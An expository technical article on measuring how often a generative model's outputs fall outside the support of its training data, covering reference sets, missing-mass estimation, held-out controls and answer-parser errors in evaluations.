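# Measuring how often a generative model's outputs fall outside its training support

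## What is measured when outputs are checked against the training support

A generative model learns from examples and then produces new objects of the same kind, such as sentences, computer code or images. Most of its outputs resemble the training data, but some could never have appeared there, however much data was collected. These outputs lie outside the *support* of the training data, which is the set of outputs that the data-generating process can produce with non-zero probability. For example, if that process never puts two squares in one image, an image with two squares is outside the support. The out-of-support rate is the probability that a sample from the model falls outside a set chosen to represent this support.

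### From next-token probabilities to whole strings

The main case is the generative sequence model, of which large language models are the best-known kind. It handles text as a string of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which their example model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. In the textbook's example, the program draws "all", and the model then assigns 0.77 to "the". The program repeats these steps until it draws a special end token. The text a user supplies at the start is called the prompt.

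The probability of a whole output x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step, with the prompt as part of the context throughout:

P(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁…xₙ)

These products may not add up to one over all finite strings, because some models assign some probability to sequences that never end, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023). In practice, a length limit cuts these sequences off.

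Suppose a small model is trained on strings such as "x=417;", where the integer is uniform on 200 to 599. Each token is one character, and the vocabulary includes characters, such as "!", that never occur in the training strings. The prompt is "x=", and the semicolon is the end token. A perfect model would assign probability 1/4 to each of the first digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 1/10 to each second digit, 1/10 to each third digit, and 1 to the semicolon. Each of the 400 permitted outputs, such as "417;", would therefore have probability 1/400.

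A real model only approximates this. It will mostly produce outputs like "417;", which is inside the training support. Occasionally it may produce "731;", which a program can parse as an integer but which lies outside the range, or "4!7;", which a program can't parse.

### Why some probability always falls outside

A neural network first computes a score z for each token in the vocabulary. The standard way to turn the scores into probabilities is the softmax, which *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) gives as

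p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token ever gets probability zero. If the score of "!" lies 12 below the score of "1", then "!" is about six millionths as probable as "1", which is tiny and still positive. A product of positive numbers is positive too. Hence, as Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out, a softmax language model gives positive probability to every string over its alphabet. In the integer example that covers "731;" and "4!7;", and also a full page of exclamation marks. (Computer arithmetic can round an extremely small probability down to zero, but nobody would see an output that rare in a sample anyway.)

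Training does little to push these probabilities all the way to zero. The loss on an observed token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Unless the model's zeros match those of the true distribution exactly, it gets a lower loss by leaving a little probability everywhere. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) make this argument in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They describe a language model as a mixture of the true next-word distribution and a small share of a nearly uniform one, which they call an idealized assumption. They demonstrate the problem with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, smoothed with a uniform distribution. Once the sampler draws a word outside the 5-gram support, the next prediction depends on a context that never appeared in training,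 and the text is nonsense from there on. One bad draw can therefore make further bad draws much more likely.

Tokenization provides a cleaner case because the forbidden set is known exactly. A tokenizer splits any text into tokens in one fixed way, though its vocabulary would usually allow many other splits. Those other splits cannot occur in tokenized training data of any size. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax models still assign them probability. The paper defines a "canonicality rate", the probability that a sampled token string is the split the tokenizer would have made. One minus that rate is an out-of-support rate, with the set of canonical token strings as the reference. A program that checks only the final characters would miss these cases, since the text is the same either way.

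Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero before sampling. Another way to get exact zeros is to replace the softmax with a function such as sparsemax, which, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains, assigns zero probability to low-scoring tokens. Neither method guarantees that the right tokens get zero probability.

Theorists have also studied the stricter question of whether a generator can ever leave the target set. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) builds on a definition by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, under which a generator is consistent if, after finitely many training examples, everything it can produce is an unseen member of the target language. A softmax model with unmodified sampling can leave any set that omits even one finite string, so the open question for such a model is how often it does.

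### The out-of-support rate

Let S be the reference set, the set that a given measurement treats as inside the training support. Let x be an output drawn from the model with a stated decoder, the rule that turns next-token probabilities into an output. The out-of-support rate is

R = P(x ∉ S)

Unparseable outputs are not in S, so they count towards R. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's error rate in the same form, as the probability that a sample falls in a set of errors that has probability zero under the training distribution. For a model with prompts, the paper averages the probability of an error given a prompt c over a prompt distribution μ. The same averaging applies to R. In the integer example, μ puts all its weight on the prompt "x=".

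The out-of-support rate R depends on the model, the prompts, the decoder and the reference set. Some invented figures show how much each matters. Suppose the trained model gives probability 0.247 to each of the first digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, 0.004 each to 1 and 6, 0.002 to 7, and the remaining 0.002 to characters that are not digits. After any first digit, it always adds two random digits and a semicolon.

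| Prompt | Decoder | Reference set | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| x= | draw from the unmodified probabilities | 200 to 599 | 1.2% |
| x= | always take the most probable token | 200 to 599 | 0 |
| x= | draw from the unmodified probabilities | 100 to 999 | 0.2% |
| x=7 | any | 200 to 599 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row, the reference set applies to the whole integer, including the 7 in the prompt, so no continuation can bring that integer into the range.

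A low R does not make a model good. Kalai and colleagues note that a model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know" (provided that answer counts as valid) or if it recites random examples from error-free training data. Similarly, a model that outputs "200;" every time would have an R of zero but would have failed to learn the distribution.

There is, however, a firm link in one direction between R and how well the model fits. A research note, *PCFG vs LLM*, derives it for a model trained on strings from a formal grammar, with the grammar as the support. Write P for the true distribution, Q for the model's and q for the probability that a sample from Q lies in the support, so that R = 1 − q. Inside the support, Q equals q times some distribution Q′ that sums to one there. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q) over true data, therefore splits into two parts:

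KL(P‖Q) = −log q + KL(P‖Q′)

The last term cannot be negative, so q is at least exp(−KL(P‖Q)), and R is at most 1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q)). Vieira and colleagues prove essentially the same identity for tokenization. They show that discarding the non-canonical strings and rescaling the rest reduces the model's KL divergence from the true distribution by exactly minus the logarithm of the canonicality rate.

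For the integers, the lowest possible loss is log 400, about 5.99 nats per string (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A model whose expected loss on fresh data is 0.02 nats above that has an R of at most about 2%. R may be far smaller, because the excess loss may come from uneven probabilities within 200 to 599. The bound holds only when S is the true support and the decoder samples from the unmodified probabilities.

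Kalai and colleagues use the model's own probabilities to sort valid strings from random errors. They show that the generative error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate in that task, minus one correction term for miscalibration and another for the ratio of valid strings to errors. This lower bound can be substantial for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound isn't useful for a rule like "between 200 and 599", which a model can learn to apply almost perfectly, so any outputs outside that range must come from a poor fit.

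### Unusual prompts and unusual outputs

In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" usually describes an input unlike the training data. The out-of-support rate concerns outputs, and an ordinary prompt can lead to an impossible output. For example, "731;" may follow the ordinary prompt "x=". Kalai and colleagues likewise list out-of-distribution prompts as one of several causes of error.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, score inputs and outputs separately. They trained a summarization model on BBC articles, and when they gave it CNN articles, it often produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. They then tested whether scores computed from the output could distinguish BBC articles from those of other sources, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On a set of CNN and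 Daily Mail articles, perplexity, which reflects how improbable the output is under the model, scored 0.424. A score based on the distance between the output's internal representation and those of the training outputs reached 0.958. These figures measure how well each score detects a different source, and a summary of an article from a different source can still be valid, so they can't be converted into a value of R. They are still evidence against using the model's own confidence in place of a check on the output.

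Some prompts have probability zero under the training distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which no continuation can turn into a valid string. As with "x=7", R is useless here because it is 100% whatever the model does. The researchers instead checked whether the completed strings had equally many a's and b's, and 43.7% did. Two further models, trained with extra helpful or extra misleading data, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts. Test loss does not measure behavior on such prompts, because the true distribution does not define what should follow them.

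*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to six formal languages and five architectures, and no architecture performed best in every case. On the input side, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) separates test cases that were merely rare in training from those outside the support altogether, for transformers that write programs. Outside the support, the models' performance fell very little on new program behaviours and a great deal on new syntactic structures. These results all describe how a model handles test cases that an experimenter picked for being unusual. R is informative only if the prompts have a valid completion.

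### Why people measure it, and in what order

One advantage of this check is that no human has to judge the outputs. A parser can decide whether a program is syntactically correct, and a simple comparison can decide whether an integer is in range. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) makes this kind of test part of learning. An "invalidity oracle" labels examples as clearly invalid, and the learner must fit the data while almost never generating anything the oracle would reject.

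The other attraction is scientific. For natural language, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) concedes in a footnote, it is not entirely clear what the "true" distribution even means. With artificial data the experimenter wrote the rule and knows the truth. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, on pictures with three columns. The first column held a triangle or nothing, the second a square or nothing, the third a pentagon or nothing. A small fraction of the generated images showed the same shape twice. Nobody has to argue about whether those images are errors, and the fraction rose significantly when the researchers retrained the model repeatedly on its own output. (For data whose distribution covers every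 value, they use a threshold version of the support, the ε-support.)

The experimenter first chooses the reference set and writes a checker, a program that parses each raw output and labels it inside the set, outside it or unparseable. The experimenter then fixes the prompts and the decoder before drawing any samples, and reports both with the result. The estimate of R is the fraction of samples that the checker labels outside or unparseable.

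## Choosing the reference set

In the running example, the reference set S is easy to choose because someone wrote down the rule that the integers run from 200 to 599. Often nobody has written a rule, or the process that produces the data has no sharp boundary. Researchers then use other sets, ranging from the list of training examples to a region that holds 95% of the true probability. In the integer example, a perfect sampler (a model whose distribution equals the true one) can produce outputs outside S 0%, 5% or 37% of the time, depending only on the choice of S.

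### The training examples themselves

The simplest reference set is the empirical support, the set of outputs that actually occur in the training data D:

S = {x : x occurs in D}

The checker looks up each output in D and labels it outside if it finds no exact match. This needs no theory of the data, and two people with the same D get the same labels. If D contains no errors, an output that matches must be possible.

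The trouble comes from the outputs that don't match. Suppose D consists of 400 independent draws from the 400 permitted integers. Some integers come up several times and others never. The chance that a given integer never comes up is

(1 − 1/400)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 147 permitted integers are missing from D. A perfect sampler produces one of them 37% of the time, and exact match counts every one as a failure. With 2,000 training draws, the same sampler would fail only 0.7% of the time.

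The table compares three models after 400 training draws. The third is the imperfect model from the previous section, whose outputs fall outside the range 1.2% of the time.

| Model | Seen in training | Unseen but within 200 to 599 | Outside 200 to 599 | Fails exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies random training strings | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect sampler | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0 | 36.7% |
| Imperfect model | 62.5% | 36.3% | 1.2% | 37.5% |

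Exact match ranks the copier first and barely separates the other two, because it counts both valid new outputs and errors as failures. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) uses "innovation" for outputs that are not in the training data and "hallucination" for outputs outside the support of the true distribution. If the training data is free of errors, every hallucination is also an innovation, so the exact-match failure rate is an upper bound on the out-of-support rate. In the table, that bound is 37.5%, while the true rate is 1.2%.

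The bound is much tighter for arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava assume that at most K statements are true, a tiny share of all possible statements, and that the training data gives no reason to think any unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. If U is the set of unseen statements, then on average at most a fraction K/|U| of the model's innovations will be true, so nearly all of them will be false. Birthdays nearly satisfy the second assumption, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help you guess the next person's. The integers clearly violate it, since anyone who has read 400 of the training strings would bet on "347;" over "731;", even if neither had appeared.

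More data solves the problem for 400 integers, but probably not for sentences. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) say that people would probably keep producing new sentences even after we had collected many orders of magnitude more text than is now available for training.

### How much the training data missed

The 37% in the example is the *missing mass*, the total true probability of everything that does not occur in the training data:

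M = Σ p(x), summed over all x not in D

This is exactly the rate at which a perfect sampler fails exact match. Computing it directly requires the true distribution p, but there is an estimate that requires only the training data. It goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it now carries both names. If n is the number of draws and N₁ the number of values that occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

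M ≈ N₁ / n

This works because a draw's value is missing from the other n − 1 draws exactly when it occurs only once in the sample. So N₁/n is the share of draws that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Among 400 draws from the 400 integers, about 147 values should occur exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.368, compared with a true figure of 0.367.

The guarantees for small samples are weak. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use a bound under which the estimate is within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the missing mass with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 0.31 for 400 draws, which is nearly useless, and 0.03 for 40,000. (The typical error is smaller, since the bound has to hold for any distribution.)

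The share of facts seen once, which set the lower bound on birthday errors in the previous section, is the same Good–Turing estimate. Kalai and Vempala show that this bound can't be raised much in general. They construct a calibrated program that repeats memorized facts and mixes in random unseen statements, with an error rate close to the estimate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which the hallucination rate followed the novelty of the training set, as this theory predicts.

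### The rule behind the data

If the experimenter knows the rule that generates the data, the reference set can be the support itself:

S = {x : p(x) > 0}

If a rule defines the reference set, such as a range, a grammar or the laws of a game, an unseen but valid output passes. The gain is largest where valid outputs vastly outnumber the training examples. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) built a set of 190,000 chess images. They count at least 10⁴⁴ valid chess configurations, so requiring an exact match to a training configuration would reject almost every correct new board a model generated. Their rule-based checker takes about 2.5 seconds per 100 images. They had no such rule for photographs of hands and relied on human annotators, who needed about 12 minutes per 100.

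A rule used to define the reference set can accept outputs that the data-generating process never produces. For example, a checker for the shapes data of Aithal and colleagues might test only for repeated shapes. It would accept an image with a single triangle in the middle column, although the process puts triangles only in the first column.

A rule can also be too strict, excluding strings that appear in the training data. Training sets contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may replicate them. If one training string in a thousand were a typing error such as "4177;", a model that learned the data perfectly would fail a check against 200 to 599 about 0.1% of the time. Whoever reports the rate has to decide whether S represents the process as intended or as it ran. The KL bound on R applies only to the process as it ran.

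The rule that defines a reference set can be fully known and still exclude nothing. LeBrun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences and then treated it as the true source of the data, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. Because this source is a softmax model, it gives every string positive probability. A second model that produced only gibberish would have an out-of-support rate of zero against this source's support.

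### A threshold on probability

Aithal and colleagues deal with such cases by treating very improbable outputs as impossible. Let q be the true distribution, a probability for discrete outputs and a density for continuous ones. For a small threshold ε, the ε-support and its complement, the ε-hallucination set, are

S_ε = {x : q(x) ≥ ε}

H_ε = {x : q(x) < ε}

The threshold ε is usually set to zero or a vanishingly small value. If H_ε is defined by the strict inequality q(x) < ε, setting ε = 0 leaves it empty, because no density is below zero. Bhosale and colleagues use q(x) ≤ ε instead, so at ε = 0 the set contains exactly the points with zero density.

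The definition works well when the data forms tight clusters with almost nothing between them. For example, Aithal and colleagues' toy distributions for diffusion experiments include an equal mixture of three normal distributions, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The density is about 2.7 at each centre and about 10⁻²¹ halfway between two neighbours. The edge of S_ε lies 0.27 from each centre with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.38 away with ε = 10⁻¹². A millionfold change in the threshold therefore moves the edge by only 0.11, and a sample at 1.5 is outside S_ε with either threshold.

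A probability threshold ε is harder to set for text. LeBrun and colleagues print three sentences drawn from their artificial source, with log-probabilities between −17.4 and −41.5. If these are natural logarithms, the most likely sentence is nearly 30 billion times as probable as the least likely, so a threshold between them would reject an ordinary sample. Length causes much of the difficulty. A string of 50 random integers from 200 to 599 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, even though every integer is in range. A single ε for outputs of mixed length will mostly reject the long ones.

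For continuous data, whether a point falls inside S_ε also depends on the units of measurement, because a density has units. Suppose heights are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.0 metres. The density is 2 per metre. In centimetres, the same heights run from 150 to 200 and the density is 100 times smaller, at 0.02 per centimetre. With ε = 0.1, every height in this range is inside S_ε when measured in metres, but none is when measured in centimetres. The factor grows with the number of dimensions. For a continuous model of 64-by-64 greyscale images, rescaling the brightness from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies the density by 255⁴⁰⁹⁶, which is about 10⁹⁸⁵⁷.

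Units are only the simplest case. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), the density changes (in one dimension) according to

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use the change-of-variables formula to show that a density threshold means little on its own. For a wide class of distributions, there is an invertible map f that makes the density the same everywhere, so no threshold can separate the points. Another choice of f can reverse the ranking, so that the densest points become the sparsest. They argue that, given a perfect model of the data, whether a point counts as anomalous should not change under any continuous invertible change of description, but with a density threshold it can.

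A density of exactly zero stays zero under a change of coordinates f, provided f and its inverse are smooth. That is a good reason to keep the density threshold ε tiny, and anyone who publishes a threshold should include its units. For one-dimensional mixtures, Bhosale and colleagues instead draw a "6σ" boundary around the clusters. It measures distance in standard deviations, so switching from metres to centimetres doesn't change which points fall inside it.

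### A set that holds most of the probability

Another approach fixes how much of the true probability S must contain and leaves the density at its edge free. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, call a set A (1 − ε)-likely if

P(Y ∈ A) ≥ 1 − ε

where Y is a true answer to the given query. They count an output as a hallucination if it lies outside the chosen A. Here ε is a share of probability, whereas in S_ε it is a cut-off on the probability or density of a single output. In their example, the true answer is a linear function of the query plus normally distributed noise. Any real number is possible, so no numerical answer would ever be out of support. With ε = 0.05, they can take A to be the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles and measure how often the model leaves it.

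Some correct outputs will also count as failures. If A holds exactly 95% of the probability, a perfect sampler lands outside it 5% of the time. For the integers, such a set could be 210 to 589, which drops ten valid values at each end. The imperfect model in the table above then fails 6.1% of the time. The baseline is therefore 5%, and a rate well below that suggests that the model (or its decoder) is avoiding the rarer valid outputs.

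The definition also leaves open which 95% to keep. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many sets qualify. For a standard normal distribution, one of them keeps both tails to infinity and drops a sliver around the mean, from about −0.06 to 0.06, which nobody would choose on purpose. Jesson and colleagues settle the matter by ranking outputs by log-probability:

A = {y : log p(y) ≥ Q_ε}

Q_ε is the ε-quantile of log p(Y), the level that true answers fall below at most a fraction ε of the time. Changing metres to centimetres shifts every log-density and Q_ε by the same amount, so A stays the same, but a non-linear change of coordinates can change A. The 400 integers all have the same probability, so this version of A keeps all of them and the perfect sampler never fails.

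The value of ε should depend on the purpose. Jesson and colleagues set it to 0.05 for numerical predictions, but to 0.75 to predict the error rate on text classification tasks, so that only very probable answers would pass. Rates measured with such different settings are not comparable.

### Possible, but too rare to have been sampled

People disagree about whether an output is "out of distribution" if the true process could produce it but no realistic sample would contain it. Suppose the process is twenty minutes of random button presses in a video game, and only one run in 10¹⁰⁰ scores above 7. Someone records a million runs, and as expected, all of them score 7 or less. If a model trained on these recordings then produces a run that scores 30, that run is one of the disputed outputs.

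One answer is that a run falls within the training support if random presses can produce it. This is the right answer for deciding whether the output is an error, because the run breaks no rule of the game, whether or not it was in the training sample.

Others would count high-scoring runs as outside the training support, because every run the model learned from scored low. This view is better for deciding how far to trust the model on high-scoring runs. Training reduces the average loss, and runs with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ have practically no effect on that average. A low loss is therefore almost no evidence about how the model behaves on them.

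LeBrun and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. They trained a GPT-2 model on sentences from their artificial source and compared its probabilities with the true ones. After about five passes through the data, the model's estimates were almost perfect for both rare and common training sentences. Its probabilities for new sentences from the same source stayed too low, even though these sentences were also in the support, and the estimates were generally worse for rarer sentences.

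The true support is the better reference for an out-of-support rate, because the rate is meant to measure whether the model produces impossible things. Novelty can be reported separately. Bhosale and colleagues make a similar distinction by dividing outputs into three regions. Outputs in the ε-hallucination set count as hallucinated. The rest count as memorized if they lie within a distance δ of some training example, and as generalized if they don't. If a new training method reduces the hallucinated share, the memorized and generalized shares show whether the model has merely started to copy.

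An ε-threshold can resolve the dispute only after the experimenter chooses whether q describes scores or sequences of button presses. If every button is equally likely at every moment, every sequence is equally improbable, including the one that scores 30, so no threshold on sequence probability can separate it from the others. A threshold on the probability of the score would exclude it.

### Running the checker on held-out data

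Whatever the reference set, it is always worth holding some real data out of training as a control, running it through the same checker, and reporting the result beside the model's rate. Training examples can't serve as this control for exact match because each one matches itself. The table gives the rate to expect on held-out data if the reference set and the checker are sound.

| Reference set | Expected held-out rate | Running example |
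|---|---|---|
| Training examples | the missing mass, about N₁/n | 37% after 400 draws |
| Known rule | 0 | 0 |
| ε-support | close to 0 if ε is tiny | 0 for any ε up to 1/400 |
| Set holding at least 1 − ε of the probability | at most ε | 5% for 210 to 589 |

If held-out data fails a rule that it should always satisfy, the rule is wrong, the checker has a bug, or the data contains errors. Reading the rejected examples will usually show which.

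McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, show how much the control can change the reading of a number. They trained three models on 103 million words of Wikipedia and gave them the openings of held-out articles. They then counted how many of the generated word pairs and triples were new, meaning absent from both the training set and the preceding text. For the models, 2% to 3% of the pairs and 17% to 22% of the triples were new. Taken alone, the figure for triples might look like a sign that the models wander far from their data. But in the real continuations of the same articles, 6% of the pairs and 31% of the triples were new. By this measure the models strayed less than Wikipedia's own writers. (The decoder drew only from the 40 most probable words, and McCoy and colleagues found that a smaller cut-off of this kind reduces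 novelty.)

It is tempting to subtract the held-out rate and call the remainder the model's true error rate. That can go wrong, because a model may produce fewer of the valid outputs that S wrongly excludes. In the Wikipedia comparison, subtraction would give a negative number. The difference does have a meaning, though. Let R₀ be the probability that a true output falls outside S. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. "Everything outside S" is one such set, so

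|R − R₀| ≤ total variation distance between the model's outputs and the true distribution

If 1.2% of a model's outputs fall outside the reference set S and the true process never produces such outputs, the model's output distribution differs from the true one by at least 1.2 percentage points. This is true for any fixed S, however badly chosen. In practice both rates are estimates, so the gap is evidence of a difference only if it exceeds the sampling noise.

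The control can't detect a reference set that is too wide. Held-out integers pass whether the checker accepts 100 to 999 or only 200 to 599, but the wider range hides most of the imperfect model's failures. To catch this, the experimenter can give the checker some outputs known to be impossible, such as "731;" or a triangle in the middle column, and confirm that it rejects them.

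## Counting outputs that cannot be parsed

Before a checker can compare "417;" with the range 200 to 599, its parser must convert the string to an integer. A poorly written parser may reject good outputs or extract a valid integer from a bad one, and these mistakes can easily change the out-of-support rate more than the model's own errors do.

### From raw text to a label

The parser first has to find where the output starts and ends. In the running example, the output starts right after the prompt "x=" and ends at the first semicolon, and the parser ignores anything later. *PCFG vs LLM* uses the same convention, counting a sample as grammatical if it begins with a valid string and the stop token, whatever comes after them. A program that always generates eight tokens might return "417;x=88", and the parser should keep only "417;". If the prompt supplies part of the integer, as "x=7" does,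 the parser has to add that part back. Chat models often write an explanation before the answer, so researchers usually ask for the answer after a fixed phrase that the parser can find.

The next step, normalization, removes differences in spelling that don't matter for the kind of data being checked. Chemists write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, and *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) notes that one molecule has many such strings, because the writer can start at any atom. A checker that looks molecules up in a list must first convert each string to a canonical form. Converting everything to lower case is harmless for multiple-choice letters but would corrupt SMILES strings, where "C" and "c" stand for different kinds of carbon atom.

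The parser then tries to build the object. It should match the whole normalized text rather than search for a usable part. A search for three digits beginning with 2, 3, 4 or 5 finds 417 in "1417;" and so labels an out-of-range integer as inside the support.

If the parser can't build an object, the checker labels the output unparseable. Otherwise it labels the object inside or outside the training support. With each label, it should save the raw text and the reason generation stopped (an end token or the length limit), because you can't always tell the reason from the text alone.

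### A strict and a lenient parser

Suppose a strict parser accepts only digits with no leading zero, followed by a semicolon. A lenient parser also strips surrounding spaces, ignores leading zeros and allows a missing semicolon.

| Output | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
|---|---|---|
| "417;" | inside | inside |
| " 417;" | unparseable | inside |
| "417" | unparseable | inside |
| "0417;" | unparseable | inside |
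| "four hundred;" | unparseable | unparseable |
| Out-of-support rate | 80% | 20% |

A parser that also accepted number words would bring the rate to zero. These five outputs are hand-picked. In a real sample, the difference between the parsers' rates depends on how common each formatting quirk is. If 30 of 1,000 otherwise valid outputs begin with a stray space, the strict parser's rate is three percentage points higher than that of a parser that ignores the space.

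The right parser depends on whether the reference set S contains strings or integers. The process behind the training data never writes a leading space, so " 417;" is outside the support as a string, even though 417 is in range. The strict parser measures the out-of-support rate for strings, which is also the rate the KL bound applies to. The bound still holds for the lenient parser, because accepting more outputs can only lower the rate. The lenient parser is better for testing whether the model has learned the range.

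If the length limit stopped the model at "417", it might have been about to write "4178;", so "unparseable" is the safer label. But some software removes the end token before returning the text, so every complete output also lacks one. The saved stop reason distinguishes these cases.

Library functions follow different rules for parsing numbers. Python's int function turns both "0417" and "4_17" into 417. A JSON parser rejects "0417", and a C compiler reads it as octal, which makes it 271. Anyone who calls such a function without checking its rules is using a degree of leniency they didn't deliberately choose.

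### Why an output fails to parse

A high count of unparseable outputs can be caused by a bad model, a low token limit or a bad parser. Identifying the cause requires reading the outputs that failed to parse.

| Cause | Example | How it looks when read by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | "4!7;" | No sensible reading gives an integer |
| Cut off by the token limit | "41" | Fine until it stops, with no end token and a length equal to the limit |
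| Correct output, unexpected format | "four hundred;" | The integer is obvious, and the same format usually recurs |
| Refusal or comment | "I can't choose a number;" | Ordinary prose, with no integer or with an integer buried in it |
| Parser bug | "417;", rejected | The output follows the stated format exactly |

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) documents several of these in a test that required models to convert doctors' notes into JSON, a common text format for structured data. The DeepSeek and Phi models consistently wrapped their JSON in a formatting tag, which makes the output invalid even though the data inside may be correct. Other models added "helpful" text. A Llama model left out several commas in two of its responses, so the JSON itself was malformed. A checker that only reports "invalid JSON" would count all of these as the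 same error.

Truncation at the token limit can also hide another problem. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes an experiment with decoding that forces valid JSON. The model sometimes wrote newline characters until it reached the limit. JSON allows blank lines, so the constraint did not stop the model, and a higher limit would only have produced more of them.

Parser bugs are easiest to miss when the parser still returns a value. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines an extractor for mathematics answers in several languages. The extractor takes the last number after a fixed phrase, treats the full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros that follow it. In German the full stop separates thousands, so "2.000", meaning two thousand, would become 2.

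Fallback rules carry a similar risk. *ABCD* (2026) describes one in the evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options labelled A to J. As a last resort, the code accepts any of these letters standing alone, so a response such as "I cannot determine this" would count as choosing option I. *ABCD* replaces this step with a search for the full text of an answer.

None of these bugs would show up in a pile of failures, because the parser returns an answer without an error, so it helps to read some accepted outputs too. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses, which found that the parser extracted an answer 98.7% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. That is good enough for comparing accuracies that differ by ten points, but it would be poor for measuring the imperfect model in the running example, whose whole out-of-support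 rate is 1.2%.

The same check attributes 47% of the parse failures to several contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in thousands of tokens and 22% to output such as endless repetition of one character. But 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven responses, so these shares aren't very reliable.

### How far extraction errors can move a score

The best evidence on parser errors comes from tests with known correct answers. These tests measure accuracy rather than whether outputs fall inside the training support, but they use a parser for the same purpose.

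In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer, extracted that answer with a regular expression (a pattern for searching text), and compared the resulting scores with labels from a large language model. Human annotators agreed with those labels in 97.5% of 3,212 annotations.

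On open-form mathematics, more than 60% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's outputs could not be parsed, and its measured accuracy was 30.4 points too low. Parse failures accounted for 29.0 of those points, which implies that somewhat under half of the unparseable outputs contained a correct answer. Counting them all as correct would therefore have overstated the model's accuracy.

A parser can make mistakes even when the unparseable count is low. On tasks that ask for an answer from a given passage, almost all of Gemma-3 27B's outputs parsed, yet its measured accuracy was 28.7 points too low. Its answers were often too wordy to match the reference. The equivalent mistake in a support measurement is to extract "417 exactly", fail to find it among the permitted integers and label it as outside the support.

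Rankings can change too. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models, again almost entirely because of matching rather than parsing. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares extraction with human marking, using 100 questions from each of four tests and three models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 57% when marked by regular expression and 92% when marked by hand. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Gemma-3-27B led Qwen-3-32B by 80% to 79% when marked by regular expression, but trailed by 80% to 85% when marked by hand. With 100 questions, neither MMLU gap is large enough to settle which model is better, but the 35-point error on GSM8K is too large to be chance.

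Better parsing doesn't always change the conclusion. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports re-evaluating models on Korean questions with an improved extractor. The extraction failure rate fell below 15% for every model, and the rankings by category hardly changed. The researchers also read ten of the remaining failures from each model, 160 in all.

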